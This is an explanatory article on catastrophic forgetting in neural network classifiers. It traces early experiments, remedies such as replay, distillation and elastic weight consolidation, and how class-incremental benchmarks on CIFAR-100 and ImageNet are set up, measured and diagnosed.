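# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks, and how replay and distillation counter it

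## What catastrophic forgetting is

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is the sharp loss of performance on earlier-learned material that occurs when an artificial neural network trains on new material. For example, a network might accurately sort photographs into ten kinds of object. If it is then trained only on photographs of ten new kinds, it learns those but labels nearly every photograph of the original kinds as one of the new ones.

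Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, ran a longer version of this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in a hundred classes. The network learned ten classes at a time, in ten steps. After the last step it classified 7.7% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 49.8% when the same network trained on all hundred classes together. A network that recognised only the last ten classes, and did so perfectly, would score 10%, so 7.7% is about what one would expect if the network had forgotten the other ninety. With handwritten digits, learned two at a time, the network scored 19.9% after the last step and 98.2% when it trained on all the digits together. A network that perfectly recognised only the last two digits would score 20%.

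Plain fine-tuning means training on the new data with no protection for the old, and joint training means training on all the data at once. They usually serve as the lower and upper reference points for methods that try to reduce forgetting. The high score from joint training shows that forgetting doesn't happen because the network is too small. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) points out that a network that loses its first task while learning a second can learn both if examples of the two are mixed together.

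### How a classifier works

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. For a classifier it helps to cut the chain just before the last layer, as both Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Incremental Learning*, do in their surveys. Everything before the cut is the feature extractor. It turns an input x, here the pixels of a picture, into a list of numbers called features, φ(x). The last layer is the classification layer. It holds one list of weights w_k for each class k and multiplies it with the features to get a score for that class, the logit:

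z_k = w_k · φ(x)

To add a class, one adds another list of weights to this layer. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and horse, and gives a picture of a dog logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the network outputs "cat". The cross-entropy loss used in training is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class, so here it is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. If the network had given "dog" a probability of 0.99, the loss would have been 0.01.

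The training algorithm then takes a gradient step. It calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For each logit, *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) gives this response as p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. In the example, this is +0.665 for cat, −0.755 for dog and +0.090 for horse. The step therefore raises the dog logit and lowers the other two. The same error signal also travels back through the feature extractor and changes its weights. Training repeats this many thousands of times, on small batches of pictures.

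Training an image classifier on a picture unrelated to horses can slightly lower its horse logit. In ordinary training this does no harm, because horse pictures soon appear and raise the logit again. If the network learned horses in an earlier stage and their pictures are no longer in the training set, there are no horse examples to correct the drop. This is one of several causes of forgetting.

### Early experiments, 1989 to 2013

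People who worked on the first networks of this type knew that new learning would disturb old learning, but they expected less disruption than later studies found. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues thought the damage might be mild, because the effects of many small weight changes on older material would mostly cancel out.

In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, French (1999) describes how McCloskey and Cohen tested this in 1989 with sums. They taught a small network the 17 single-digit additions that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right, and then taught it the 17 that involve a two. Within the first five learning trials on the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of the ones right.

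In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a closely matched problem, its forgetting of the first pairs was again abrupt, which is why they called it "catastrophic".

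Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, approached the problem from memory research. He trained networks on items one after another, then tested whether they could distinguish studied items from unstudied ones. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Their ability to distinguish studied from unstudied items also either declined or fluctuated as learning went on, a problem that the addition experiment could not have revealed.

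These networks were tiny, and the size of the effect depended on the training material. French's 1999 review describes work by McRae and Hetherington in which interference vanished when a network was first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain. Later items resembled what the network had already learned, so learning them caused little disruption.

The first remedies changed how networks store information. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, attributed forgetting to overlap: each input activates many of the network's internal units, and many inputs share the same units, so a weight change made for one input spoils others. His fix, activation sharpening, slightly raises the activation of the most active unit or units during training and lowers the rest, until each input relies on only a few.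 He taught a network with eight internal units eleven associations, added one more, and counted the training cycles needed to relearn one of the original eleven. An ordinary network needed 330 cycles on average. Sharpening one unit reduced this to 81 and sharpening two reduced it to 53, but sharpening four gave almost no benefit (326 cycles). Because he measured relearning speed, the result does not establish that a sharpened network still had the old association when he first tested it. French also expected sharpening to reduce generalisation, because it makes a network more like a look-up table, which has no overlap and never forgets but cannot generalise to anything it has not stored.

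Rehearsal is a cruder method that mixes some of the old items in with the new ones. Several groups tried different ways of picking the old items, and according to French's review, all of these ways reduced forgetting. In 1995 Robins asked what to do when the old items are no longer available. He fed random inputs to the trained network and recorded its outputs. He called each input-output pair a pseudopattern, and trained the network on a mixture of pseudopatterns and new items. This worked less well than rehearsing the real items, but it still reduced forgetting without using any old data. Both parts of his method are still used. Training on something that represents the old data is now called replay, and using the earlier network's outputs as targets is now called distillation.

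When deep learning took off in the following decade, few people were studying forgetting. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, took it up again with what were then modern methods. Their networks had two internal layers and a softmax output, and learned an old task and then a new one. They used three pairs of tasks:

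- handwritten digits, then the same digits with the pixels in a different order
- judging whether Amazon reviews of one type of product were favourable, then reviews of another type
- a pair made up of Amazon reviews and handwritten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues trained 25 networks with randomly chosen settings for each of eight combinations of training method and activation function (the nonlinear function inside each unit). They then plotted the lowest error on the new task that any of the 25 reached at each level of error on the old one. Dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, gave the best results on all three pairs of tasks. The ranking of activation functions changed from pair to pair, which went against an earlier claim that one particular function resists forgetting. They thought much of dropout's advantage might come from allowing larger networks to work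 well, but on the reviews-and-digits pair the best networks with dropout were mostly smaller.

These results are only modestly useful for extending a classifier. Dropout improved the trade-off between performance on the old and new tasks but did not eliminate it. In all three task pairs, the new task also reused the old task's output units, so the experiments did not test whether a network could distinguish old labels from new ones.

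### Stability and plasticity

Stability is the ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity is the ability to acquire new knowledge. Either is easy to achieve alone. A network with every weight frozen is perfectly stable but can't learn new classes, while plain fine-tuning provides plasticity without stability. The difficulty of achieving both is called the stability-plasticity dilemma, and it predates the 1989 experiments.

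Average accuracy doesn't show whether a network has forgotten an old task or failed to learn a new one. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a network that scores 0% on its first task and 100% on its second because it has forgotten the first, and another that scores 100% and 0% because it has learned nothing new. Both average 50%. Most remedies for forgetting make a network more rigid to some degree, so a method can score well on old classes simply because the network has stopped learning.

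### Three versions of the problem

How hard this is depends heavily on what information the network receives with each test input. Say a network learns the handwritten digits 0 and 1 in its first step and 2 and 3 in its second, and the test image is a 2. The three versions below follow the definitions of van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias.

In task-incremental learning, the network is told that the image belongs to the second step, so it only has to choose between 2 and 3. This makes the problem much easier. One could avoid forgetting entirely by training a separate small network for each step and using the one that matches the image's step.

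In domain-incremental learning, the network is not told which step an image came from, but it does not need to work this out because the question stays the same at every step. For example, the question might be whether a digit is even or odd, and the network must answer "even" for a 2 as it did for a 0.

In class-incremental learning, the network again gets no note and must identify which of the four digits it is shown. An example is a plant-identification app that gains new species every spring, since nobody who photographs a flower will say which year's update added the species.

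Class-incremental learning is the hardest of the three for a classifier because it must separate classes that it never saw together. No training batch contained both a 1 and a 2, so the network could tell 0 from 1 and 2 from 3 perfectly without ever having practiced telling 1 from 2. All four logits also compete in one softmax, although the network learned them at different times. Masana and colleagues found that after plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the network tends to misclassify images as the most recently learned classes.

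### Why not retrain on everything

Van de Ven and colleagues write that practitioners in industry tend to periodically retrain the whole network from scratch on all the data, even though this takes a lot of computation. Continuing to train the existing network on a mix of old and new data would take less, but they report that this often gives unsatisfactory results.

Retraining also requires that the old data still exist and that using them is allowed. Masana and colleagues list cases where this isn't so. A robot may not have room to store everything it has seen. Privacy law can forbid long-term storage of patient data, or stop a company from collecting data from its customers' phones in one place. The trained network may then be the only remaining source of information about the original data.

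### The families of remedy

Replay keeps a small set of old examples, called exemplars, and mixes them into the training data of each new step. Distillation keeps a copy of the old network and trains the new one to reproduce its outputs. Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known of the penalty methods, adds a term to the loss that penalizes every change to a weight, with larger penalties for weights that seem important to the earlier classes. Other methods add parts to the network at each step, from a few units to a whole second feature extractor, so that it can learn new classes without relying only on the old weights. Many practical systems combine two or more of these methods.

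Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias tested several of them on CIFAR-100 in all three versions of the problem. The table gives percentage accuracy after the tenth step.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Distillation, using only the new pictures | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
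| Replay, 100 stored pictures per class | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Joint training | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

Almost any method works when the step is known, but the results differ more when it isn't, and replay then does best of the three remedies shown. The conditions favored replay, though, because CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class, so storing 100 per class keeps a fifth of the old data. All the networks also had early layers that were trained beforehand on a similar set of photographs and then kept fixed, which limited how much any method could lose.

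Researchers have proposed two explanations for why elastic weight consolidation falls from close to joint training to hardly better than no protection. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias suspect that the approach is unsuitable because a penalty on weight changes can preserve what the network learned about 0 and 1 but provides no way to compare a 1 with a 2. Liu and Chang blame the measure of importance, which estimates how much a weight matters from the square of the gradient. The gradient contains the factor p_k − y_k, which is close to zero for every class once the network classifies its training pictures correctly and with confidence, so the weights that matter most get almost no protection. Liu and Chang reverse the sign of the logits while measuring importance, which keeps the factor large for the correct class, and report clearly better results than the original method in class-incremental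 tests without exemplars. Both explanations could be right, since a better measure of importance would protect more of the old knowledge, but the network would still never have seen 1s and 2s together.

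## Setting up a class-incremental test on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet

Class-incremental accuracy depends on the test settings as well as the method, so anyone who builds such a test or reads its results needs to know those settings. In *iCaRL*, Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) tested the method of that name on CIFAR-100. Its average accuracy ranged from 57.0% to 68.6%, depending only on how many classes arrived at a time.

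### The datasets

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, which makes it practical to repeat an experiment many times, so most papers start with this dataset.

ImageNet-1000, also written ImageNet-1K or ILSVRC 2012, has 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Researchers usually test class-incremental methods on the validation images. Networks typically receive ImageNet images at 224 by 224 pixels, which is 49 times as many pixels as in a CIFAR image, so each run takes far more compute.

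Many papers use a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, called ImageNet-100 or ImageNet-Subset, but they choose the classes differently. Masana and colleagues take the first 100, while Zhou and colleagues shuffle the classes before taking 100. *Rethinking Class-Incremental Learning from a Dynamic Imbalanced Learning Perspective* (2024) also picks its classes at random, which gives 129,395 training and 5,000 test images. Two papers that report results on "ImageNet-100" may have tested different classes, so it's worth publishing the class list.

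### The iCaRL protocol

There was no agreed test for class-incremental learning when Rebuffi and colleagues wrote their paper, so they proposed one:

1. Put the classes in a random order and keep that order for every method.
2. Cut the list into equal groups.
3. Train on one group per step. The network sees the training pictures of the current group, plus any exemplars the method has stored.
4. After each step, test on all classes seen so far.

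The test produces an accuracy curve with one point for each group of classes learned. "iCaRL: Incremental Classifier and Representation Learning" used groups of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it used groups of 10 for a 100-class subset and groups of 100 for the full set.

Accuracy nearly always falls as classes are added, but forgetting causes only part of the fall. Choosing among 100 classes is harder than choosing among 10, even for a network that has forgotten nothing. To separate the two effects, Masana and colleagues also run joint training at every step, on all the data seen so far. The gap between the two accuracy curves indicates forgetting better than the slope of either one.

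### Starting with half the classes

In a later variant, the network learns half the classes in its first step and the rest in small groups. *Defying Imbalanced Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning* (2024) traces this to Hou and colleagues and justifies it on the grounds that real projects often begin with an existing dataset. The variant is also called "train from half" or "warm start", as opposed to "train from scratch" or "cold start" for equal groups. Zhou and colleagues write "Base50 Inc5" for 50 classes followed by groups of five, and "Base0" for equal groups. Masana and colleagues write the Base50 Inc5 test as (50/11), where 11 is the number of steps including the first.

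This variant favours methods that change the network very little, because the first classes make up so much of the test. Suppose CIFAR-100 is split into 50 initial classes followed by ten groups of five. The first 50 classes make up all of the test after the first step, 91% after the second, and 50% after the last, with an average of 70% over the 11 tests. A network that scored 80% on those classes and never learned another would average 56% accuracy. With ten equal groups, the first group's average share is only 29%.

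Kim and Han (2023) tested this weakness in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*. They trained a network on 500 ImageNet classes and then froze its feature extractor. In each of five further steps, they trained only the new classification-layer weights for 100 more classes, using no exemplars and about ten passes over the data, where most methods use 90 to 120. Accuracy averaged 67.2% and was 60.5% after the last step. Of seven published methods they compared, only Dynamically Expandable Representation, which adds a whole feature extractor at every step, did better (69.1% and 63.8%).

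Freezing works much less well when the first group is small. Masana and colleagues froze a network after the first ten classes of CIFAR-100, and even their better version scored only 14.4% after the tenth step. So a method with a good half-first score may have stopped learning after the first step. *Elastic Feature Consolidation for Cold Start Exemplar-Free Incremental Learning* (2024) likewise warns that accuracy on the large first group "heavily biases the metrics". A half-first test is still the right one for a product that launches with hundreds of classes and adds a few a year, and a frozen feature extractor may be a sensible design for it. But a good half-first score is weak evidence that a method can keep learning unless the method is also tested on equal groups.

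### Choices to make before training

The first choice is group size, the number of classes added at each step. Castro, Marín-Jiménez and colleagues (2018) explain in *End-to-End Incremental Learning* that it affects average accuracy in two opposing ways. With small groups, the early tests are easy because there are few classes to choose from, but the network goes through many updates and ends up worse. Large groups have the opposite effects. Some methods are much more sensitive to group size than others. In Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments, distillation without exemplars averaged 64.5% with 50 classes per step and 11.7% with two. Masana and colleagues leave out steps with a single new class, because some methods compute the cross-entropy loss only over the newest classes. With one class, softmax always gives that class a probability of 1, so the loss is always zero and the network learns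 nothing from it.

The next choice is how many class orders to test. Rebuffi and colleagues used ten on CIFAR-100, and Castro and colleagues used five but ran ImageNet only once. *EXACFS* (2024) uses three orders for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet-100. There are about 10^92 ways to divide 100 classes into a sequence of ten groups of ten, and Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, argue that testing a few at random gives little information about the easiest and hardest orders. To check this, they tested all 90 ways to divide six CIFAR-100 classes into a sequence of three groups of two. The easiest and hardest orders were up to 20 percentage points apart.

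With only six classes, one awkward pair matters a lot, so the spread among random orders of all 100 classes is probably much smaller. Castro and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.6 points for iCaRL over five orders, with ten classes per step. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (2022) also reports that its ranking of methods stayed the same when the order changed. Random draws will probably miss the rare bad order, which matters to someone who can't control the order in which classes arrive. Lai and colleagues propose running one easy order, one hard order and one random order, which takes no more runs than the usual three random orders. Their hard order puts similar classes, such as apples and pears, in the same group, so each group differs sharply from the one before it. Their easy order spreads similar classes across groups.

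A paper can also report several runs that all use the same order. Subedi (2026), in *Uniform Herding*, trained each method three times on a single division of CIFAR-100 and found 44.0% for the new method against 42.3% for iCaRL. The "±" values reflect only the randomness of training, so they can't show whether the 1.7-point lead would hold with a different order. Subedi lists this among the study's limitations.

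Early papers settled on a 32-layer ResNet for CIFAR-100 and an 18-layer ResNet for ImageNet. A ResNet is a standard image network in which shortcuts carry signals past groups of layers. ResNet-18 has fewer layers but is larger, with about 11 million weights against 0.46 million for ResNet-32. Many recent papers also use ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, so their results are not directly comparable with the older ones.

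Then there is the memory budget. Both Rebuffi and colleagues and Castro and colleagues allowed 2,000 exemplars for CIFAR-100 and 20,000 for ImageNet. Either budget comes to 20 pictures per class once every class has arrived. Storing 20 pictures per class from the start sounds like the same thing, but isn't. With a fixed total of 2,000, a network that has seen ten classes can keep 200 pictures of each. Masana and colleagues compared the two rules for fine-tuning with exemplars, in ten steps on CIFAR-100:

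| Storage rule | Accuracy after step 2 | After step 5 | After step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 exemplars in total | 65.7 | 51.7 | 37.9 |
| 20 exemplars per class | 49.9 | 38.9 | 34.6 |

The difference is almost 16 points early on and about three at the end, so it affects average accuracy far more than final accuracy. *Improving Vision Transformers for Incremental Learning* (2021) labels the rules T2K (2,000 in total) and R20 (20 per class), which is a good way to distinguish them. It also helps to check what counts as stored, since Subedi's method replays from a set of 2,000 images but may keep up to 6,000 between steps so that it can choose a new set later.

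Top-1 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class has the highest score, while top-5 accuracy only requires the right class to be among the five highest scores. Rebuffi and colleagues used top-1 for CIFAR-100 and top-5 for ImageNet, as did Castro and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues give top-1 for both in their main comparison. Top-5 is very lenient in the early steps, because random guessing is right half the time when a network has seen only ten classes.

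Finally, the tester needs pictures for choosing settings such as the learning rate (the size of each gradient step). CIFAR-100 has no separate validation set, so these must come from the training data. Masana and colleagues reserve 10% of it, or 50 pictures per class. Subedi reserves 20 per class for validation and another 30 for analysing the features. ImageNet's official validation pictures already serve as the test set, so the tester has to set aside training pictures there too. A person who adjusts settings after seeing the test scores is tuning on the test set. This is so even though the algorithm never sees the scores, which is the reason Rebuffi and colleagues give for arguing that repeated testing can't cause overfitting.

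### Settings in papers from 2025 and 2026

The datasets have changed little, although Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels, now often appears beside or instead of ImageNet-100. CIFAR-100 in ten steps of ten classes is the closest to a common setting. Subedi uses only this setting. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (Xu and Krawczyk, 2026) adds a 20-step version, and *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) adds groups of 5 and 20 classes. *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (2026) uses up to 50 steps on CIFAR-100 and 100 steps on ImageNet-1000.

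Training on half the classes first and then adding the rest in steps is also still used. *REDAR* (2026) calls this setup standard and uses 2, 5 or 10 further steps, while *EFC++* (2025) reports results both for this setup and for classes split equally across all steps.

Recent papers differ more over storage. *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* gives its replay baselines 20 stored samples per class, and Subedi keeps the old total of 2,000 samples for replay. *EFC++*, Xu and Krawczyk, and *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) study methods that store no images. The last two both train ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-100 and average over five runs. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* starts from a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, so its scores belong in a separate comparison.

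Two tests with the same label can still differ. Xu and Krawczyk's table lists the method LDC at 51.4% final and 69.4% average accuracy on ImageNet-100 in ten steps, both copied from an earlier paper. When they ran LDC's public code under their own protocol, they got 41.7% and 58.7%. These gaps of about ten points are larger than most improvements that papers in this field report.

### Four measures from one table

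All the usual measures come from a table of accuracies a(t,k), where a(t,k) is the accuracy on group k after step t, with the network choosing among all classes seen so far. If group k has n_k classes and every class has the same number of test pictures, the accuracy over everything seen by step t is:

A_t = (n_1·a(t,1) + … + n_t·a(t,t)) / (n_1 + … + n_t)

When all groups have the same number of classes, this is the plain mean of the row. Some papers, including Subedi's, define accuracy as the plain mean even when group sizes differ. In a test that starts with half the classes, that would give a later group of five classes as much weight as the first 50.

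For a test with T steps, the four measures are:

- Average incremental accuracy = (A_1 + A_2 + … + A_T) / T
- Final accuracy = A_T
- Forgetting = the mean, over groups 1 to T−1, of [the highest a(t,k) reached at any step − a(T,k)]
- New-class accuracy = the mean of a(t,t) over steps 2 to T

New-class accuracy is the least standardised of these measures, and papers often plot it step by step instead of averaging it. The version here leaves out step 1 because every method begins with an ordinary training run. Backward transfer, which is closely related to forgetting, is the mean of a(T,k) − a(k,k) over the same groups. It equals the negative of forgetting whenever each group's accuracy peaks at the step that introduced the group.

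Here is an invented example with two methods, P and Q, and three groups of ten classes. All numbers are percentages.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | All classes seen (A_t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P after step 1 | 90 | | | 90 |
| P after step 2 | 70 | 80 | | 75 |
| P after step 3 | 50 | 60 | 85 | 65 |
| Q after step 1 | 90 | | | 90 |
| Q after step 2 | 88 | 72 | | 80 |
| Q after step 3 | 84 | 66 | 36 | 62 |

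For P, the average incremental accuracy is (90 + 75 + 65) / 3 = 76.7, and the final accuracy is 65. Group 1 has dropped from 90 to 50 and group 2 from 80 to 60, so forgetting is (40 + 20) / 2 = 30. New-class accuracy is (80 + 85) / 2 = 82.5. The same sums for Q give:

| Measure | P | Q | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average incremental accuracy | 76.7 | 77.3 | Q |
| Final accuracy | 65 | 62 | P |
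| Forgetting (lower is better) | 30 | 6 | Q |
| New-class accuracy | 82.5 | 54 | P |

Q retains what it has learned but is getting worse at learning new classes, and its good second step still raises its average accuracy. Q would rank first in a paper that reported only average accuracy and forgetting. Someone deploying the network after step 3 would probably prefer P, since Q recognises barely a third of the images from the newest classes.

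Average accuracy is more useful if people use the network after every step, and final accuracy is more useful if only the last version matters. New-class accuracy is the measure most likely to show that a method has stopped learning. *PASS++* (2024) tested a frozen feature extractor on CIFAR-100 and found good accuracy over all classes seen but quite low accuracy on the new ones.

The forgetting measure needs the most care because it also counts the part of a drop that comes only from having more classes to choose from. Masana and colleagues therefore consider it less useful in class-incremental learning and use accuracy as their main measure. A method can also have low forgetting because it never learned a group well. This may have happened in Subedi's experiments, where removing distillation raised forgetting from 17.2 to 28.9 points but lowered final accuracy by only 1.5. For both to be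 true, the network without distillation must have reached higher peak accuracy on the old groups.

Rankings in real comparisons also change depending on whether they use average or final accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tested 17 methods on CIFAR-100 with five classes per step. iCaRL averaged 63.5% and FOSTER, which adds parts to the network, averaged 63.4%. After the last step, FOSTER had 49.4% accuracy and iCaRL had 45.1%.

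### The missing first step

Papers can also calculate average incremental accuracy differently. Rebuffi and colleagues report 64.1% for iCaRL on CIFAR-100 with ten classes per step, and 68.6% with 50. Castro and colleagues ran the public iCaRL code and report 60.5% and 61.8%, respectively. They attribute the gap to leaving the first step out of their average, since they don't count learning the first classes as incremental.

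With 50 classes per step there are only two steps, so an average that leaves out the first step is just the final accuracy. If the final accuracy is 61.8% and the average over both steps is 68.6%, accuracy after the first step must have been 75.4%, which is plausible for 50 classes.

Castro and colleagues' explanation fits less well with ten classes per step. Including the first step would raise the average from 60.5% over nine steps to 64.1% over ten only if first-step accuracy were 96.5%. That looks too high, since Masana and colleagues' baselines reached 80.7% on their first ten classes, and a stronger baseline in *Improving Vision Transformers for Incremental Learning* reached 90.0%. First-step accuracy of 90% would explain about three of the 3.6 points. The remainder is small compared with the variation between class orders, and the two papers averaged over different numbers of orders,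 so the explanation probably accounts for most of the gap.

Including the first step in the average can change which method scores higher. With ten classes per step, Castro and colleagues' method averages 63.6% without the first step. This is slightly below the 64.1% in the iCaRL paper, but that figure includes the first step. Without it, iCaRL averages 60.5%.

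## Finding out what a network has lost, and why

An accuracy table shows how much a network has forgotten, but not which part is responsible. The classification layer may no longer predict the old classes, or the feature extractor may no longer separate them. The network may also never have learned to tell the old classes from the newer ones. A few tests that need little computation can distinguish these cases. The output is a sensible place to start because the arithmetic is simplest there.

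### What one new picture does to the old classes

For example, a network has learned classes A and B and now has an extra output for a new class, C. If a picture of C produces logits of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, as in the earlier example with cats, dogs and horses. This time the correct class has the lowest score, so the gradients (probability minus target) are +0.665, +0.245 and −0.910. Training on the picture raises C's logit and lowers both old ones, A's more than B's because A had the higher probability.

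Training on each picture of C lowers the network's outputs for A and B in this way, and plain fine-tuning includes no pictures of A or B to raise them again.

The push also affects pictures that are not in the batch. The gradient on the weights of class k is (p_k − y_k)·φ(x), so a step on the new picture x changes the logit of any other picture x′ by

−η · (p_k − y_k) · [φ(x) · φ(x′)]

where η is the learning rate. The part in square brackets measures how much the features of the two pictures overlap. For a rough example, freeze the feature extractor, set η to 1 and let φ(x) have length 1. After five steps on the picture of C, its logits are 0.33, 0.11 and 2.56. Now take an old picture of A that also started with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and whose features overlap with those of the new picture by 0.5. Its logits are now 1.17, 0.55 and 1.28, so the network labels it C. Real learning rates are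 much smaller and the change takes more steps, but it needs no change in the features at all.

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) used the same simplification to derive a limit on how far old logits can move. An old picture's logits don't change if its features don't overlap with those of the new pictures. But overlap doesn't always cause forgetting, since training again on the same data involves complete overlap and does no harm. They inferred that forgetting should be worst when new classes are moderately similar to old ones, and their experiments on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100, supported this.

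The old logits fall only because all classes share one softmax. *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) points out that a task-incremental network computes the loss over the current group of classes alone, so training on a picture of C doesn't directly change the outputs for A and B. Any forgetting that remains in that setting must come from changes in the features.

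### How the damage reaches the features

In a real network the feature extractor changes too, because old and new classes share its weights. A training step on a batch of new pictures changes the loss on old pictures by approximately −η · (g_old · g_new), where η is the learning rate, g_new is the gradient from the new batch, and g_old is the gradient that a batch of old pictures would have given. If the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the old loss rises. Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, list such conflicts among the immediate causes of forgetting. A tester with some old pictures can measure the conflict at any point in training.

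Ramasesh and colleagues looked for the layers where this does most damage. They split CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and trained several types of network on one group and then the other. Each group had its own classification layer, which ruled out competition at the output. They then ran three checks:

- They compared each layer's output before and after training on the second group. The early layers hardly changed, while the late ones changed a lot.
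- They froze the first few layers during training on the second group. The network learned that group about as well as before.
- They put the last few layers back to their earlier values after all training had finished. Accuracy on the first group rose significantly, and by more than when they did the same with the early layers.

In *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, Kalb and Beyerer (2022) found the same pattern in networks that label every pixel of a picture. They trained a network on 15 classes of object and then on five more. To test a layer, they fed its output from the new network into the next layer of the old network and measured how well this hybrid did on the old classes. When they tested late layers of the feature extractor, the hybrid kept only about 30% of the old network's score if the new network had been trained with plain fine-tuning,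 but about 90% if it had been trained with elastic weight consolidation or a similar penalty method. The networks trained with penalties scored badly on their own, but their features still held most of what they had apparently forgotten.

### Reading a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table with one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. Every cell counts how many test pictures of the row's class received the column's label, so correct answers lie on the diagonal. For class-incremental learning it helps to keep the classes in the order in which the network learned them and then add up the cells by group. Here is an invented example with 1,000 test pictures per group, after the third step:

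| True group | Predicted as group 1 | Predicted as group 2 | Predicted as group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 400 | 150 | 450 |
| Group 2 | 100 | 500 | 400 |
| Group 3 | 20 | 30 | 950 |
| Total | 520 | 680 | 1,800 |

The bottom row is the quickest place to see new-class bias. An unbiased network would assign about 1,000 pictures to each group, but this one assigns 1,800 to the newest. The 400 on the diagonal counts every group 1 picture that received any group 1 label, including wrong ones such as "cat" for a dog. Only the full matrix separates these errors from correct answers.

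Rebuffi and colleagues published confusion matrices for four methods on CIFAR-100, each trained on ten groups of ten classes in turn. Plain fine-tuning predicted only classes from the last group. A network whose feature extractor was frozen after the first group favoured that group, since its features were learned from those classes. Distillation without exemplars favoured recent groups, though less strongly than plain fine-tuning. Their method, iCaRL, spread both its correct answers and its errors almost evenly across the classes.

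The iCaRL paper takes the evenness of its confusion matrix as a sign that iCaRL doesn't suffer from catastrophic forgetting, which goes too far. A network that had lost a little of every class would also have an even matrix, and iCaRL still scores below joint training. The plots also make rare errors stand out more than they should, because the colours show log(1 + count). On that scale, a single error looks about a sixth as strong as 80 correct answers.

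Individual cells of a confusion matrix can also be informative. In Kalb and Beyerer's experiments, after plain fine-tuning, the network classified buses, cars and boats as trains, and cows and horses as sheep. Trains and sheep were among the five new classes. We would expect this from the gradient arithmetic, because an old class that resembles a new one gets a high probability on the new pictures, so training pushes it down strongly. But the features may also have been unable to separate buses from trains in the first place, and the matrix can't show which explanation is right.

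### The linear-probe test

A linear probe tests the features without the network's own classification layer. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. Freeze the feature extractor.
2. Run the training pictures through it once and save their features.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the saved features with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test pictures.

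To measure forgetting, researchers run the same probe on a copy of the network saved just after it learned the old classes. Lanzillotta and colleagues call the drop in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting and the drop in the probe's accuracy deep forgetting. If the network's accuracy drops but the probe's doesn't, the features still hold the information and the classification layer fails to use it. The probe needs plenty of labelled old data, so it works as a laboratory test but not as a repair. A team that must delete its old data can run the probe only before the deletion.

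Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, give a worked example. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in ten steps with no protection and followed the first ten classes:

| Measurement on the first ten classes | After step 1 | After step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own accuracy | 54.8% | 0.0% |
| Probe on the last features | 61.6% | 46.8% |
| Probe on the first block of layers | 64.5% | 66.7% |

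They conclude that the knowledge is mostly still there and that the network has lost access to it, but the numbers support a weaker claim. The probe chooses among only ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy, while the network has to choose among 100. The probe on the first block is also more accurate than the whole network ever was, which suggests that fairly generic features are enough to separate these ten classes. A good control would be to train the same probe on a network that never saw these classes, and to count only the accuracy above that control as retained knowledge.

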